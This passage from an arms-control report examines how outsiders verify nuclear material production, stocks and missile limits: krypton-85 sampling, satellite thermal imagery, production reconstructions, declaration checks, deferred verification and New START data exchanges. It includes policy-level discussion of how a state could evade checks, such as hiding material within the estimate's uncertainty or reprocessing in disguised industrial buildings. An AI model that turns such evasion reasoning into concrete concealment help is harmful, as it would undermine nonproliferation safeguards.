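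American intelligence also missed the Soviet shift from diffusion to centrifuges. In July 1964 an estimate judged significant uranium production by centrifuge "unlikely", citing the size of the Soviet diffusion complex. Soviet engineers had been running a pilot centrifuge plant in a former diffusion building at Novouralsk since 1957. Bukharin writes that the full industrial plant there was complete by 1964, while Podvig dates its three phases to 1964–66.

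The formula helps to explain how the United States could miss this plant. Podvig estimates that it added about 0.72 million SWU a year and raised Novouralsk's capacity by roughly 40 per cent. At 50 kWh per SWU, it would have needed about 4 megawatts, less than half a per cent of the electricity already going to the site. The early Soviet machines were probably less efficient, but even if they used ten times as much electricity, the increase would have been well inside the 15 per cent margin on Reeves's estimate.

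Soviet officials also worked to keep the centrifuges secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project after the war, went home and patented the design in the West. The officials decided not to protest, because that would have revealed their own work on centrifuges. One participant later complained bitterly that this secrecy had kept the Soviet Union from patenting its own design abroad.

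Missing the centrifuges would have made American estimates too low, while overrating the diffusion plants would have made them too high. The errors may have partly cancelled out, but nobody at the time could have known that.

### Krypton-85

Plutonium production has a more useful by-product, krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. It forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor, and most of it stays in the fuel until workers at a reprocessing plant cut up the rods and dissolve them. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so ordinary filters don't catch it and rain doesn't wash it out of the air.

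Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, assumes that separating 8 kilograms of plutonium, one significant quantity, releases at least 128 terabecquerels (128 trillion radioactive decays per second) of krypton-85. An operator could in principle capture about 99 per cent of the gas by cooling the exhaust until the krypton separates. Experimental systems have done this, but Schoeppner knew of no reprocessing plant that did it routinely. A secret plant would have to rely on what was essentially a prototype, and an accident could release a large amount of stored gas at once.

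In the 1950s British Canberra aircraft flew secret missions over the Soviet Union, usually above 6 kilometres, and filled pressure bottles with air for analysis at home. American U-2s flew similar missions well into the 1960s. The atmosphere then held little krypton-85 to obscure the Soviet contribution, because significant releases had begun only in 1944, when the United States started producing plutonium.

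Later, independent American scientists estimated Soviet plutonium production from published measurements of krypton-85 across the Northern Hemisphere. They subtracted what American plutonium production had released and corrected for radioactive decay. Most of what remained had to come from Soviet plants. There was no comparable atmospheric record for enriched uranium. In *Quantities of Fissile Materials in US and Soviet Nuclear Weapons Arsenals*, von Hippel, Albright and Levi (1986) could set a rough upper limit on the Soviet plutonium stockpile from public information, but not on the stockpile of highly enriched uranium.

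### Detection by distance

A total for half the planet, built up over decades, does not show whether a particular plant is running this month. For that, the sensor has to be much closer. Researchers tested how close by taking weekly air samples at five distances from the reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, in West Germany, between 1985 and 1988. These are the results for four of the distances:

| Distance from plant | Chance of detecting 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in a weekly sample | Smallest amount detectable in a week |
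|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 km | 80–90% | 2 g |
| 5 km | 70% | 40 g |
| 39 km | 40% | 200 g |
| 130 km | 15% | 1,000 g |

The percentages originally referred to separating 4 kilograms of plutonium a week from the fuel at Karlsruhe, which released an average of 28 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium. Fuel for weapon-grade plutonium spends less time in the reactor and releases about half as much krypton per kilogram, so the same percentages apply to 8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a week. At distances up to 40 kilometres, the false alarm rate was below 3.5 per cent.

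The amounts in the right-hand column seem to be what a sensor could detect in favourable weather, although Schoeppner describes them as reliably detectable. At 130 kilometres, a weekly sample would fail to detect even eight times the listed amount 85 per cent of the time. The distances also do not apply to other places. Because of local wind patterns, the smallest detectable amount 60 kilometres from the Tokai plant in Japan was 6,300 grams a week, much more than at 130 kilometres from Karlsruhe.

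Repeated sampling helps if the plant keeps running. A station 39 kilometres away with a 40 per cent chance of detecting the plant each week would have a 92 per cent chance of detecting it within five weeks, if the weeks were independent. They are not fully independent, because the wind can blow away from the station for a long time. At a weekly false alarm rate of 3.5 per cent, the station would also produce nearly two false alarms a year.

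### Why background gas hides small plants

Searching a whole country for secret plants is much harder, partly because decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85 in the air. Schoeppner's *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* gives a Northern Hemisphere background of 1.36 becquerels per cubic metre in 2010. A small plant's plume soon thins until it adds less to this background than the measurement uncertainty. Large civilian plants also produce plumes. La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's emissions when Schoeppner was writing.

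A network of fixed stations dense enough to find a small secret plant would cost too much, so Schoeppner considers taking air samples at random places, perhaps with drones. If the detectable part of a plume covers 1 per cent of the search area on a given day, 50 random samples would have about a 40 per cent chance of hitting it, and 150 would have a 78 per cent chance. Schoeppner calculates that an area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of China or the United States, would need about 50 samples a day for a 90 per cent chance of detecting significant reprocessing. For a plant separating only one or two bombs' worth a year, the number rises to about 150 a day.

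False alarms would also be a problem here. In the Middle East study, a sample counts as suspicious if it exceeds the expected level by more than two standard deviations (a measure of normal variation). If errors are normally distributed, about 2.3 per cent of clean samples would exceed that threshold by chance, or roughly one a day if 50 samples are taken daily.

Schoeppner and Glaser conclude in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* that a worldwide search at feasible cost could detect only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week. At that rate, a country could make 52 bombs' worth of plutonium a year, so even a much smaller programme would matter a great deal. The krypton-85 background would fall if civilian reprocessing stopped. In the Middle East study, ending reprocessing at La Hague and Sellafield would eventually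 reduce the number of samples needed from 50 to 100 a day to about 10. Britain has since stopped reprocessing, but France has not.

Satellites would not necessarily find a reprocessing plant either. Schoeppner cites a design for a "quick and simple" plant inside an ordinary industrial building, such as a dairy or winery, that already has suitable stainless-steel tanks. Builders could in theory finish it in four to six months, and it could then separate up to one significant quantity of plutonium a week without giving off distinctive heat. Its workers would probably receive high doses of radiation. The plant would also need spent fuel from a reactor, which might be easier to find than the plant itself.

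### Is it running, or how much is it making?

Confirming that a known plant has shut down is much easier than estimating its output. To estimate output from krypton-85, an analyst needs to know how much the wind diluted the gas, whether the plant released it steadily or in bursts, and the history of the fuel. Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains at least 32 terabecquerels of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium, while fuel from a heavy-water reactor making weapon-grade plutonium contains about 17. The same reading could therefore correspond to one kilogram of plutonium or to almost two, even with perfect weather data.

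These difficulties matter little if a government says its plant is closed, because any clear peak of krypton-85 downwind contradicts the claim unless another plant could have caused it. One day without a peak is weak evidence of closure, since the wind may have blown the gas elsewhere, but months without one are good evidence.

Detection still depends on how close the sensor is to the plant. Schoeppner modelled Israel's plant at Dimona, assuming it separates 18 kilograms of plutonium a year. A sensor in south-western Jordan would detect the plant's krypton-85 on about 10 per cent of days, whereas two or three stations close to the plant, in the most common wind directions, could monitor it almost constantly. North Korea's plant at Yongbyon is harder to monitor because the local terrain and winds keep the gas near the site. If the plant separated one significant quantity of plutonium every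 two months, a sensor in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, would detect the gas on about 15 per cent of the days when the plant released it. A sensor outside the country would probably detect nothing. In the 1990s Russia and the United States cooperated to put CIA detection equipment in the Russian embassy in Pyongyang.

Heat can similarly reveal reactors and diffusion plants. A diffusion plant turns more than 90 per cent of the electricity it uses into heat, which it must release through cooling towers or into nearby water. Zhang and von Hippel found that satellite images with one-metre resolution could show vapour above cooling towers, and that coarser thermal images from the American Landsat-5 satellite could show the warm roofs of large diffusion plants. In *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, Bernstein (2001) studied Landsat images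 of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio and concluded that for most of the year, in clear weather, they could very probably show such a plant in operation.

The buildings at Portsmouth were unusually good targets. The narrowest of the three main ones was about 170 metres wide, and each pixel in a Landsat-5 thermal image covers 120 metres. The main diffusion buildings at the Soviet plants were only 50 to 70 metres wide, so a pixel would have mixed the warm roof with the cooler ground beside it. In a companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants Are Not Operating*, Zhang and von Hippel add that the method works only if the operator makes no significant effort to conceal what the plant is doing.

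### What newer sensors have improved

The biggest recent improvement in satellite imagery is how often satellites take pictures. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, write that groups of small satellites can photograph the entire planet every day, and that intervals of a few hours may soon be possible. Radar satellites can image sites at night and through most clouds. In 1957, cloud ruined a U-2 flight over the plutonium complex near Krasnoyarsk, and the CIA could not try again the next morning. Software can now flag changes at a site for analysts to check. But heat sensors had improved much less by 2021. The commercial ones that Glaser and Niemeyer list have pixels 90 to 120 metres wide, hardly better than Landsat-5's.

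Krypton detectors are getting better too. A standard measurement needs at least 200 litres of air, and German monitoring stations have used 10,000 litres collected over a week for greater accuracy. Newer detectors trap single krypton atoms with lasers and magnetic fields and count them directly, instead of waiting for some to decay. They may need only one or two litres of air and a few hours. That would make sampling by drone much more practical, although it would not remove the background krypton.

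Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, reports that frequent commercial satellite images show regular bursts of steam since January 2026 beside a new reprocessing plant in Gansu province, China. Reprocessing needs hot nitric acid, so the steam probably means that the plant has started working. The plant is designed to handle 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which at about 1 per cent plutonium would yield some 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 250 significant quantities. The steam gives little indication of how much of this capacity is in use. Kobayashi also could not tell from the images whether the fuel factory next door was operating. China stopped reporting its civilian plutonium holdings in 2017, so there are no official figures to compare with the images.

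Centrifuge plants remain the hardest to detect. Glaser and Niemeyer suggest monitoring the uranium that enters and leaves a known plant, which avoids having to estimate its electricity use. A plant with a capacity of one million SWU a year takes in about seven large cylinders of natural uranium every two weeks and sends out about four smaller cylinders of reactor fuel material. Making one significant quantity of HEU would use enough separative work to reduce the output by about 60 per cent of one cylinder. This method could work well, but it requires monitors at the gate.

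### The best later estimate

Podvig's estimate of 1,250 tonnes of HEU, plus or minus 120 tonnes, is the best later reconstruction of Soviet production. It relied on published details, such as when buildings opened and by what factor a plant had increased its capacity, rather than on better sensors. Podvig used these details to piece together how the four enrichment plants had grown, and estimated that they had produced about 400 million SWU by the end of 1987.

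He then subtracted the work used for other products. Fuel for power stations, including exports, took about 107 million SWU, fuel for submarines and other ships 28.5 million, and research reactor fuel 0.5 million. This left 264 million SWU for weapon-grade uranium, enough to make 1,250 tonnes at 211 SWU per kilogram.

Most of the error comes from the estimate of separative work. Podvig puts the uncertainty in the 400 million SWU at about 5 per cent, or 20 million. Adding the uncertainty about fuel for power stations and ships raises it to 22 million, equivalent to about 110 tonnes of HEU. The unknown share of uranium-235 in the tails contributes an error of 40 tonnes. Podvig treats the two errors as independent, so he combines them as √(110² + 40²), which is about 117 tonnes, and rounds the result to 120. The 5 per cent is his own judgement of the quality of the historical evidence, so the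 true error could be larger.

An error of 10 per cent is small for a programme this secret, and a large improvement on 1986, when outsiders could not estimate Soviet HEU at all. But it amounts to 120 tonnes, enough for 6,000 warheads at Podvig's allowance of 20 kilograms of HEU each. Much of the uncertainty is about when each plant received new machines. If an expansion of one million SWU a year began twelve months earlier than Podvig assumes, the Soviet Union could have made almost 5 tonnes more HEU.

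## Can existing stocks of fissile material be checked without access?

Podvig's estimate of 1,250 tonnes covers what the Soviet Union produced, but a limit on a stock applies to what a state still has. Other governments would have to subtract everything the state has used up or sold, then locate the rest. They can attempt the subtraction from abroad, but locating the material is much harder.

### Why a stock is harder to see than a plant

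A secret production programme needs raw material, energy and people. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2005 study, describes a programme that would use 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium a year to make ten significant quantities. A plutonium reactor with that output would give off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and satellites could detect it. A centrifuge plant would be easier to hide, but the whole programme would still need at least several hundred people, any of whom might reveal it.

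Once the material exists, a state no longer needs the facilities that produced it. Uranium metal is so dense that 1,250 tonnes would fit in a cube about four metres across, although storing it that way would start a chain reaction. Satellites can easily recognise purpose-built nuclear bunkers, so a state hiding material would more likely choose a warehouse in an industrial complex. It could keep staff and traffic to a minimum and move the containers in ordinary vans without an escort. The National Academies thought that satellites and other national technical means would probably miss such a store, and that it would most likely be found through a leak by someone who knew about it.

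JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had reached a similar view in a 1992 study, *Verification of Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads and Controls on Nuclear Materials* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1993). According to the study, stored plutonium emits only weak gamma rays and some neutrons, and a thick-walled bunker blocks both. Neither satellites nor aircraft could identify an undeclared plutonium bunker. The aircraft in question were those allowed under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, which let states photograph each other's territory from the air at a resolution of 30 centimetres. Sharper pictures would not have helped, because a plutonium bunker looks like any other bunker.

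They thought remote monitoring was very good for confirming that a declared plant had shut down and for spotting large construction projects early. It might also reveal the sudden removal of hundreds of warheads from a known depot, but probably not a gradual removal. For stored plutonium, they saw no alternative to keeping an inventory, which requires the owner's cooperation.

Drell and colleagues also give a formula for how good monitoring has to be. Let B be what a state gains from an undetected violation, D what it loses if the other side detects one, and P the chance of detection. On average, cheating gains the state (1 − P)B − PD. This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

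P > 1 / (1 + D/B)

A 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the loss from being caught would be nine times the gain from cheating undetected, but the chance must be 50 per cent if the loss and gain are equal. Russia wanted Western aid in 1992 and had a lot to lose, yet the JASON scientists still judged that national technical means alone would fall short. Russia presumably has less Western goodwill to lose now, so the chance of detection would need to be higher.

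### The dispute over a cut-off treaty

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. In its simplest form it would leave existing stocks alone, so nobody would have to count them. Some governments think it should go further. In 2014, for example, South Africa expressed scepticism about a treaty that restricted only future production, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Japan assumes the CD presidency*. Podvig's *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* treats whether to cover existing stocks as one of the main questions still open.

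In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) called for talks on an "effectively verifiable" cut-off treaty, to finish within five years. In July 2004 the George W. Bush administration announced that it supported a treaty but would not accept one with verification provisions. *Should And Can the FMCT Be Effectively Verified?* (Zhang, 2008) quotes the May 2006 White Paper in which the administration explained its reasons. It argued that even very extensive inspections would not give high confidence that states were complying. They might also expose secrets central to the security of important members, and cost so much that many countries would hesitate to carry them out.

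The administration proposed that each state instead rely on "national means and methods", meaning national technical means plus commercial satellite images and other open sources.

Centrifuges lent some support to the American argument. Drell and colleagues had considered a plant making two tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 100 warheads. It would need about 450,000 SWU a year if it started from natural uranium, but only 20,000 if it started from uranium already enriched to 20 per cent. A 20,000-SWU centrifuge plant would fit in an ordinary factory, and they knew of no way to detect it remotely unless it had an accident. However, inspectors at declared plants could look for the roughly 11 tonnes of 20 per cent uranium it would need each year.

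Zhang, a nuclear policy researcher, replied that national means and methods would work worst in the countries where the treaty mattered most. He believed that India, Pakistan and Israel were still producing material for weapons, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states within the NPT had stopped. Satellites could confirm that a large American or Russian diffusion plant had closed, but they would help little with the small reprocessing plants and centrifuge plants in those three countries. They also could not show whether a former weapons plant that stayed open was now making only civilian fuel.

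Zhang accepted that a state could hide a small centrifuge plant even from inspectors. He argued that a few bombs' worth of uranium a year would transform the position of a state with no nuclear weapons but would matter much less to one that already had a stockpile. This argument is more persuasive for the United States than for Pakistan or Israel, because a plant making five bombs' worth a year would produce enough for a hundred bombs in twenty years, a large addition to a small stockpile.

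Zhang cited an estimate that inspecting the enrichment and reprocessing plants of all eight states would cost $80 million to $130 million a year. To protect secrets, he proposed managed access, in which inspectors see only agreed parts of a site, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also worried that under a treaty without inspectors, a government could stop its satellite companies from selling images to a rival, or buy up every image of a sensitive site, and that the treaty would provide no agreed way to settle the resulting disputes.

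The US government had been more optimistic in 1999, when a State Department official said that routine monitoring of all production plants, combined with inspections of suspicious sites, could make verification effective. The National Academies also thought it very unlikely that a state could hide a complete production programme over time if it made detailed declarations and cooperated with inspectors. They were much less confident about finding existing material. The White Paper's pessimism therefore seems more justified for stocks than for production, which a cut-off treaty would mainly limit.

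Negotiations on a fissile material cut-off treaty have not begun. They are supposed to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus and often achieve little (Arms Control Association, *Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) at a Glance*). The Conference's *Agenda for the 2026 session* has no separate item for the treaty. At the Conference this year, the United States complained that China was the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons, according to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research centre. China said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" (Larson and Tandon, 2026, *US says new nuclear deal should include China*).

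The NPT's review conference ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row (The Straits Times, *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*). Negotiators had already removed or weakened a reference to dismantling or converting fissile material plants, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

A narrower treaty might be easier to agree on. Podvig (2025), in *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, suggests banning only weapon-grade material. This would exempt most civilian material and most naval fuel, leaving much less to verify. But uranium enriched to just below the limit would need very little further work to become weapon-grade.

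### Checking a declaration against production history

If a state declares its stock, others can check whether the figure fits what the state could have produced. The amount produced should equal the present stock plus whatever the state has used in nuclear tests, burned in reactors, sold or lost in waste. Some of these checks need no access. For example, analysts can compare the declared production with old satellite photographs to find months when a plant looked busy but its records show no production.

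Inspectors with access can also test whether a logbook's paper and ink are as old as they should be, and look for suspiciously smooth output figures. They can measure physical traces of past production, a practice called nuclear archaeology. In a reactor with a graphite core, neutrons slowly change the isotopic mix of impurities such as titanium. The change grows with the amount of plutonium the reactor has made, so inspectors can reportedly use graphite samples to estimate its lifetime production to within about 2 per cent. For the American graphite reactors at Hanford, which made 67.4 tonnes of plutonium, that would still leave an uncertainty of about 1.3 tonnes.

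Uranium stocks are harder to check. In principle, inspectors could measure how much uranium-235 is missing from the depleted uranium that the enrichment plants left behind. In the United States alone, that would mean examining about 500,000 tonnes in some 60,000 steel cylinders, and the National Academies doubted that the result would be accurate enough to be useful. Checking a random sample of cylinders against the plants' records would be more practical.

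South Africa had the most thorough check of this kind. It built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and in 1993 gave the IAEA a full history of the programme. Inspectors could go to any relevant place and interview former staff. They used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its output day by day, and measurements of some of the depleted uranium supported their calculations. They accounted for the uranium to within 25 kilograms, about 5 per cent of the declared stock. That uncertainty still equals one significant quantity, even though the weapons programme was one of the smallest in history and South Africa cooperated almost completely.

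Even an honest government may not know exactly how much fissile material it has. The official figure for all the plutonium the United States has ever made or acquired is 2.8 tonnes higher than its current stock plus what it has recorded as used or lost. The gap equals 350 significant quantities and is probably due to poor measurement and record-keeping, not theft.

### How much could a declaration leave out?

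Suppose a state has made 1,000 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium and still has all of it. Outsiders have estimated the total to within 10 per cent (100 tonnes either way) with 95 per cent confidence. They will challenge the state's declaration only if it falls below that range.

The state can't safely hide 100 tonnes, because it doesn't know exactly what the outsiders' estimate will be. If the estimate turns out slightly high, a declaration of 900 tonnes will fall below the range. The National Academies calculated that a state leaving out an amount equal to one-fifth of the uncertainty would have a 94 per cent chance of passing, and that its chances would fall quickly if it left out more. The table extends their calculation to this example, assuming normally distributed errors and 20 kilograms of HEU per warhead, the amount that Drell and colleagues use.

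| HEU left out | Warheads' worth | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.5% |
| 20 tonnes | 1,000 | 94% |
| 50 tonnes | 2,500 | 84% |
| 100 tonnes | 5,000 | 50% |
| 150 tonnes | 7,500 | 16% |

A cautious cheat could therefore leave out enough material for about 1,000 warheads. If the stock were 100 tonnes of plutonium, at 4 kilograms per warhead, a fifth of the uncertainty would be 2 tonnes, enough for 500 warheads.

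The figures in the table apply only if the state has to guess the outsiders' estimate. If the estimate has already been published, as Podvig's has for the Soviet Union, the state can declare a figure just inside the range. If the published estimate is 1,000 tonnes and the state really made that much, it could declare 900 and hide 100, enough for 5,000 warheads, with no risk of failing this test. If it had made 1,100 tonnes, it could hide 200. Governments using this test would do better to keep their estimates secret until they receive the declaration.

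Drell and colleagues thought that even 1,000 hidden warheads would not be threatening while each side had many thousands, but that the tolerable number would fall as arsenals shrank. In June 1992 the American and Russian presidents agreed to reduce their strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 each, so they were evidently willing to accept a difference of 500. Five hundred warheads would take 10 tonnes of HEU, or 1 per cent of the production in the example.

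Reducing the stock also does not reduce the error. If the state turned 900 of its 1,000 tonnes into reactor fuel under observation, outsiders would still be unsure about 100 tonnes of past production, which is as much as the state would say it had left. The same would be true of AI chips if outsiders knew only roughly how many a country had acquired.

Full access would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it. The National Academies expected an uncertainty of at least 4 per cent for HEU and 2 per cent for plutonium even after an exhaustive examination. They judged that, given the stocks at the time, Russia or the United States could still hide enough material for several hundred weapons, China enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, India or Israel enough for one or two at most.

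### Declare now, check later

Much of the material that inspectors would want to measure is inside weapons, whose designs are secret. Pavel Podvig and Joseph Rodgers proposed deferred verification in 2017 to get around this. The state declares its whole stock at the start. Inspectors check everything outside the weapons programme by established methods. They accept the state's own figure for the material in weapons until the state has dismantled the weapons, and then they measure it.

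An example from the National Academies shows why the later measurements are useful. A state declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. If each weapon contains only 4 kilograms, the other 100 kilograms could be in 25 undeclared weapons. If the state then dismantles 50 weapons of the same type and hands over 250 kilograms, each evidently contained 5 kilograms, and the remaining 250 kilograms are probably in the other 50 declared weapons.

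But this only confirms that the declared plutonium exists. If the state had 600 kilograms and declared 500, it could hand over all 500 and keep 100. Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser have examined how a state might exploit deferred verification to keep more than it declared. To detect the undeclared plutonium, others would have to examine the state's production history or find the hidden store.

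Deferred verification also postpones access but still requires it. Inspectors must visit the civilian stocks from the beginning and the dismantlement sites later. Drell and colleagues suggest that the state protect its weapon designs during dismantlement by grouping different types of warhead into batches, such as seven warheads of five types together containing 200 kilograms of HEU and 50 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors would search the building before the warheads arrived, wait outside during the dismantlement and measure the combined material afterwards. They would learn the total for the batch but not how much was in each warhead.

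A state could hand over the sensitive details of its stocks in encrypted form, as the National Academies propose, and both sides could agree to decode them if a question arose. The state could not then change its account to fit what the inspectors found.

### Showing the evidence unasked

A state can also try to prove its compliance without a treaty or a partner. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, call this demonstrative verification. The state makes a clear commitment, publishes the procedure it will use to demonstrate compliance, and arranges the evidence so that anyone with commercial satellite images can check it. France did something similar when it dismantled its plants for making weapons material, though it invited foreign observers to watch on site.

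In one detailed example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100. It makes a secret list of 200 empty silos and publishes a hash of each entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry. Nobody can identify the silo from the hash, but the hash won't match if the state later changes the entry. Every six months, a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, determines which entry the state must reveal. The next day, the state opens that silo for satellites to photograph.

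If the state had missiles in 50 of the 200 silos it listed as empty, each demonstration would have a 25 per cent chance of selecting one of them. After eight demonstrations, or four years, the chance of exposure would be about 90 per cent. These odds hold only if the state has too little time to empty the chosen silo. Patton and Podvig consider one day short enough, but they also estimate that removing a missile's front section takes at least several hours and removing the rest takes several more, so a shorter interval would be safer.

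One proposal for stored nuclear weapons is to place barriers outside the doors, along with metal containers or reflectors that show up clearly on radar. Regular satellite images could then show whether anyone had moved them. A state could presumably do the same at a store of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If the barriers stayed in place, that would be good evidence that nothing large had left through those doors, and no inspector would have to go near the building. But satellite images could not show how much material was inside. To show that the store held the declared 50 tonnes, the state would have to let somebody in to measure the containers of material before it put up the barriers.

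## How did satellites and data exchanges verify limits on missiles and warheads?

A nuclear warhead in a bunker is as hard to see from orbit as a container of plutonium. So when the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their long-range nuclear forces in the 1970s, they counted launchers: missile silos, submarine missile tubes and, later, heavy bombers. Launchers are large, slow to build and usually in places the other side already knows. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on missile launchers, both signed in 1972, and SALT II, signed in 1979. None of these agreements let either side inspect the other.

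### Launchers and counting rules

The interim agreement froze the number of silos and submarine tubes on each side. SALT II also covered heavy bombers and set a combined ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side, which was to fall to 2,250. Neither agreement counted warheads or spare missiles in storage.

Silos were particularly well suited to satellite monitoring. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that an American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres wide, so digging one produces around 1,100 cubic metres of earth. The work also takes heavy equipment, usually far from any city. Submarines, bombers and truck-mounted launchers are assembled in a few buildings at well-known locations, so analysts can watch what comes out.

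A satellite can't see how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo. The treaties therefore used counting rules, which assigned each launcher a number or category based on something the other side could observe. Under SALT II, once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several, even if it actually carried fewer. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, some silos for single-warhead missiles looked just like those for multiple-warhead missiles, so the Soviet Union had to count them all as silos for multiple-warhead missiles.

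Other counting rules give too low a figure. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. For missiles on submarines, New START used the number of warheads actually loaded, which is much harder to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the American figures. The US Navy had 14 missile submarines with 20 usable tubes each, or 280 launchers. With two submarines in overhaul, at most 240 tubes held missiles, and these carried around 1,000 warheads, or about four each. A Trident II missile can carry eight, so fully loading all 240 would have raised the total to 1,920. That is more than New START allowed for the entire American force, and the submarines would have looked the same in satellite images.

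### Keeping the evidence in view

The interim agreement and SALT II repeated the ABM Treaty's promises on non-interference and concealment. SALT II also dealt with telemetry, the readings a missile transmits during a test flight. An eavesdropper can use them to work out how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases, neither of which is visible in a photograph of a silo. The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where this would impede verification. This rule was bound to cause disputes, since only the state running the test knew what was on the encrypted channels.

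The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to discuss such problems in private. It worked best on practical questions. In 1976, for example, the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers it had to remove as new submarines entered service. It admitted the delay and agreed not to start sea trials of any more of these submarines until it had caught up, which it did within months.

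The commission also worked out how each side should dismantle a launcher so that the other could see it had gone. Morić and Korda summarise the later rules under New START:

| Item | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| Missile silo | Remove the door, dig out the silo and fill the hole |
| Submarine tube | Remove the hatch and make the tube too small for any missile |
| Mobile launcher | Cut off the part that raises and fires the missile, then paint the vehicle so that it stands out |
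| Heavy bomber | Cut up the aircraft and leave the fuselage in the open for at least 60 days |

The 60-day display gave satellites many chances to photograph the bombers without clouds in the way. Cutting up the bombers mattered as much as displaying them, because a state could have flown intact bombers back out of the desert.

### The disputes of the 1980s

By the mid-1980s the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of violating most of the arms control agreements between them. President Ronald Reagan set out the American case early in 1987 in a directive, now available as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. It is a one-sided document, but it is careful about how strong the evidence was on each point:

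| Soviet activity | American finding |
|---|---|
| Building the radar near Krasnoyarsk | Violation |
| Operating air-defence radars during anti-missile tests | Probable violation, but not enough evidence for a full assessment |
| Developing anti-missile equipment that crews could set up quickly at new sites | Potential violation, ambiguous evidence |
| Preparing to reload anti-missile launchers quickly | Ambiguous |
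| Giving anti-aircraft missiles some ability to stop ballistic missiles | Not enough evidence |
| Exceeding the agreed size limit for underground nuclear tests | Likely violation, with the methods of measurement under review |

The firmest finding in the table was about a huge fixed building. American satellites could photograph where it stood and which way it faced. Most of the weaker findings depended on what a piece of equipment could do or why its operators had switched it on.

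The dispute over "new types" of missile shows how much verification depended on telemetry. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based long-range missile. A missile could count as new if it differed from an older one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its new type. American officials said the SS-25 was an illegal second one, while Soviet officials called it a permitted update of the old SS-13. To settle this, the Americans needed to measure differences of a few per cent, but according to Reagan the Soviet Union was encrypting almost all its missile telemetry. The Soviet Union also complained, among other things, that large new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the ABM Treaty.

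The two governments never settled the SALT II disputes. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the treaty. The Senate had never ratified it, and even if ratified it would have expired at the end of 1985. At a special session of the commission in July, American officials said that, if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more launchers or missile warheads than the Soviet Union did. They asked the Soviet Union to show similar restraint, and it refused. On 28 November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles.

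The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended better. Ford (2020), then a senior State Department official, recounts in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that Washington refused to conclude START until Moscow dealt with the radar. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then admitted that it was "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it. Satellites had supplied the evidence years earlier, but Soviet leaders seem to have conceded only once they wanted the next treaty more than the radar.

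### What New START added

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. A launcher counted as deployed if it had a missile in it.

At the start, each side gave the other the coordinates of its missile, submarine and bomber bases, with site diagrams and the number and type of weapons at each. They exchanged updated figures twice a year. Between updates, they notified each other when a launcher left the factory, gained or lost its missile, moved to another base or was sent for scrap. They also notified each other when a bomber spent more than 24 hours away from its declared bases. To avoid another argument about encryption, each side handed over telemetry from up to five test launches a year.

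Satellite pictures are much more useful alongside exchanged data. If the latest figures list ten bombers at a base and a photograph shows fourteen, an analyst can check whether a notification explains the other four.

Counting warheads still required inspectors. They could visit operating bases up to ten times a year, and on each visit they chose only one deployed missile and counted the objects on its front end through a cover that hid the design. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than its owner reported, ten random checks would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile. Up to eight other visits a year covered things like empty or eliminated launchers.

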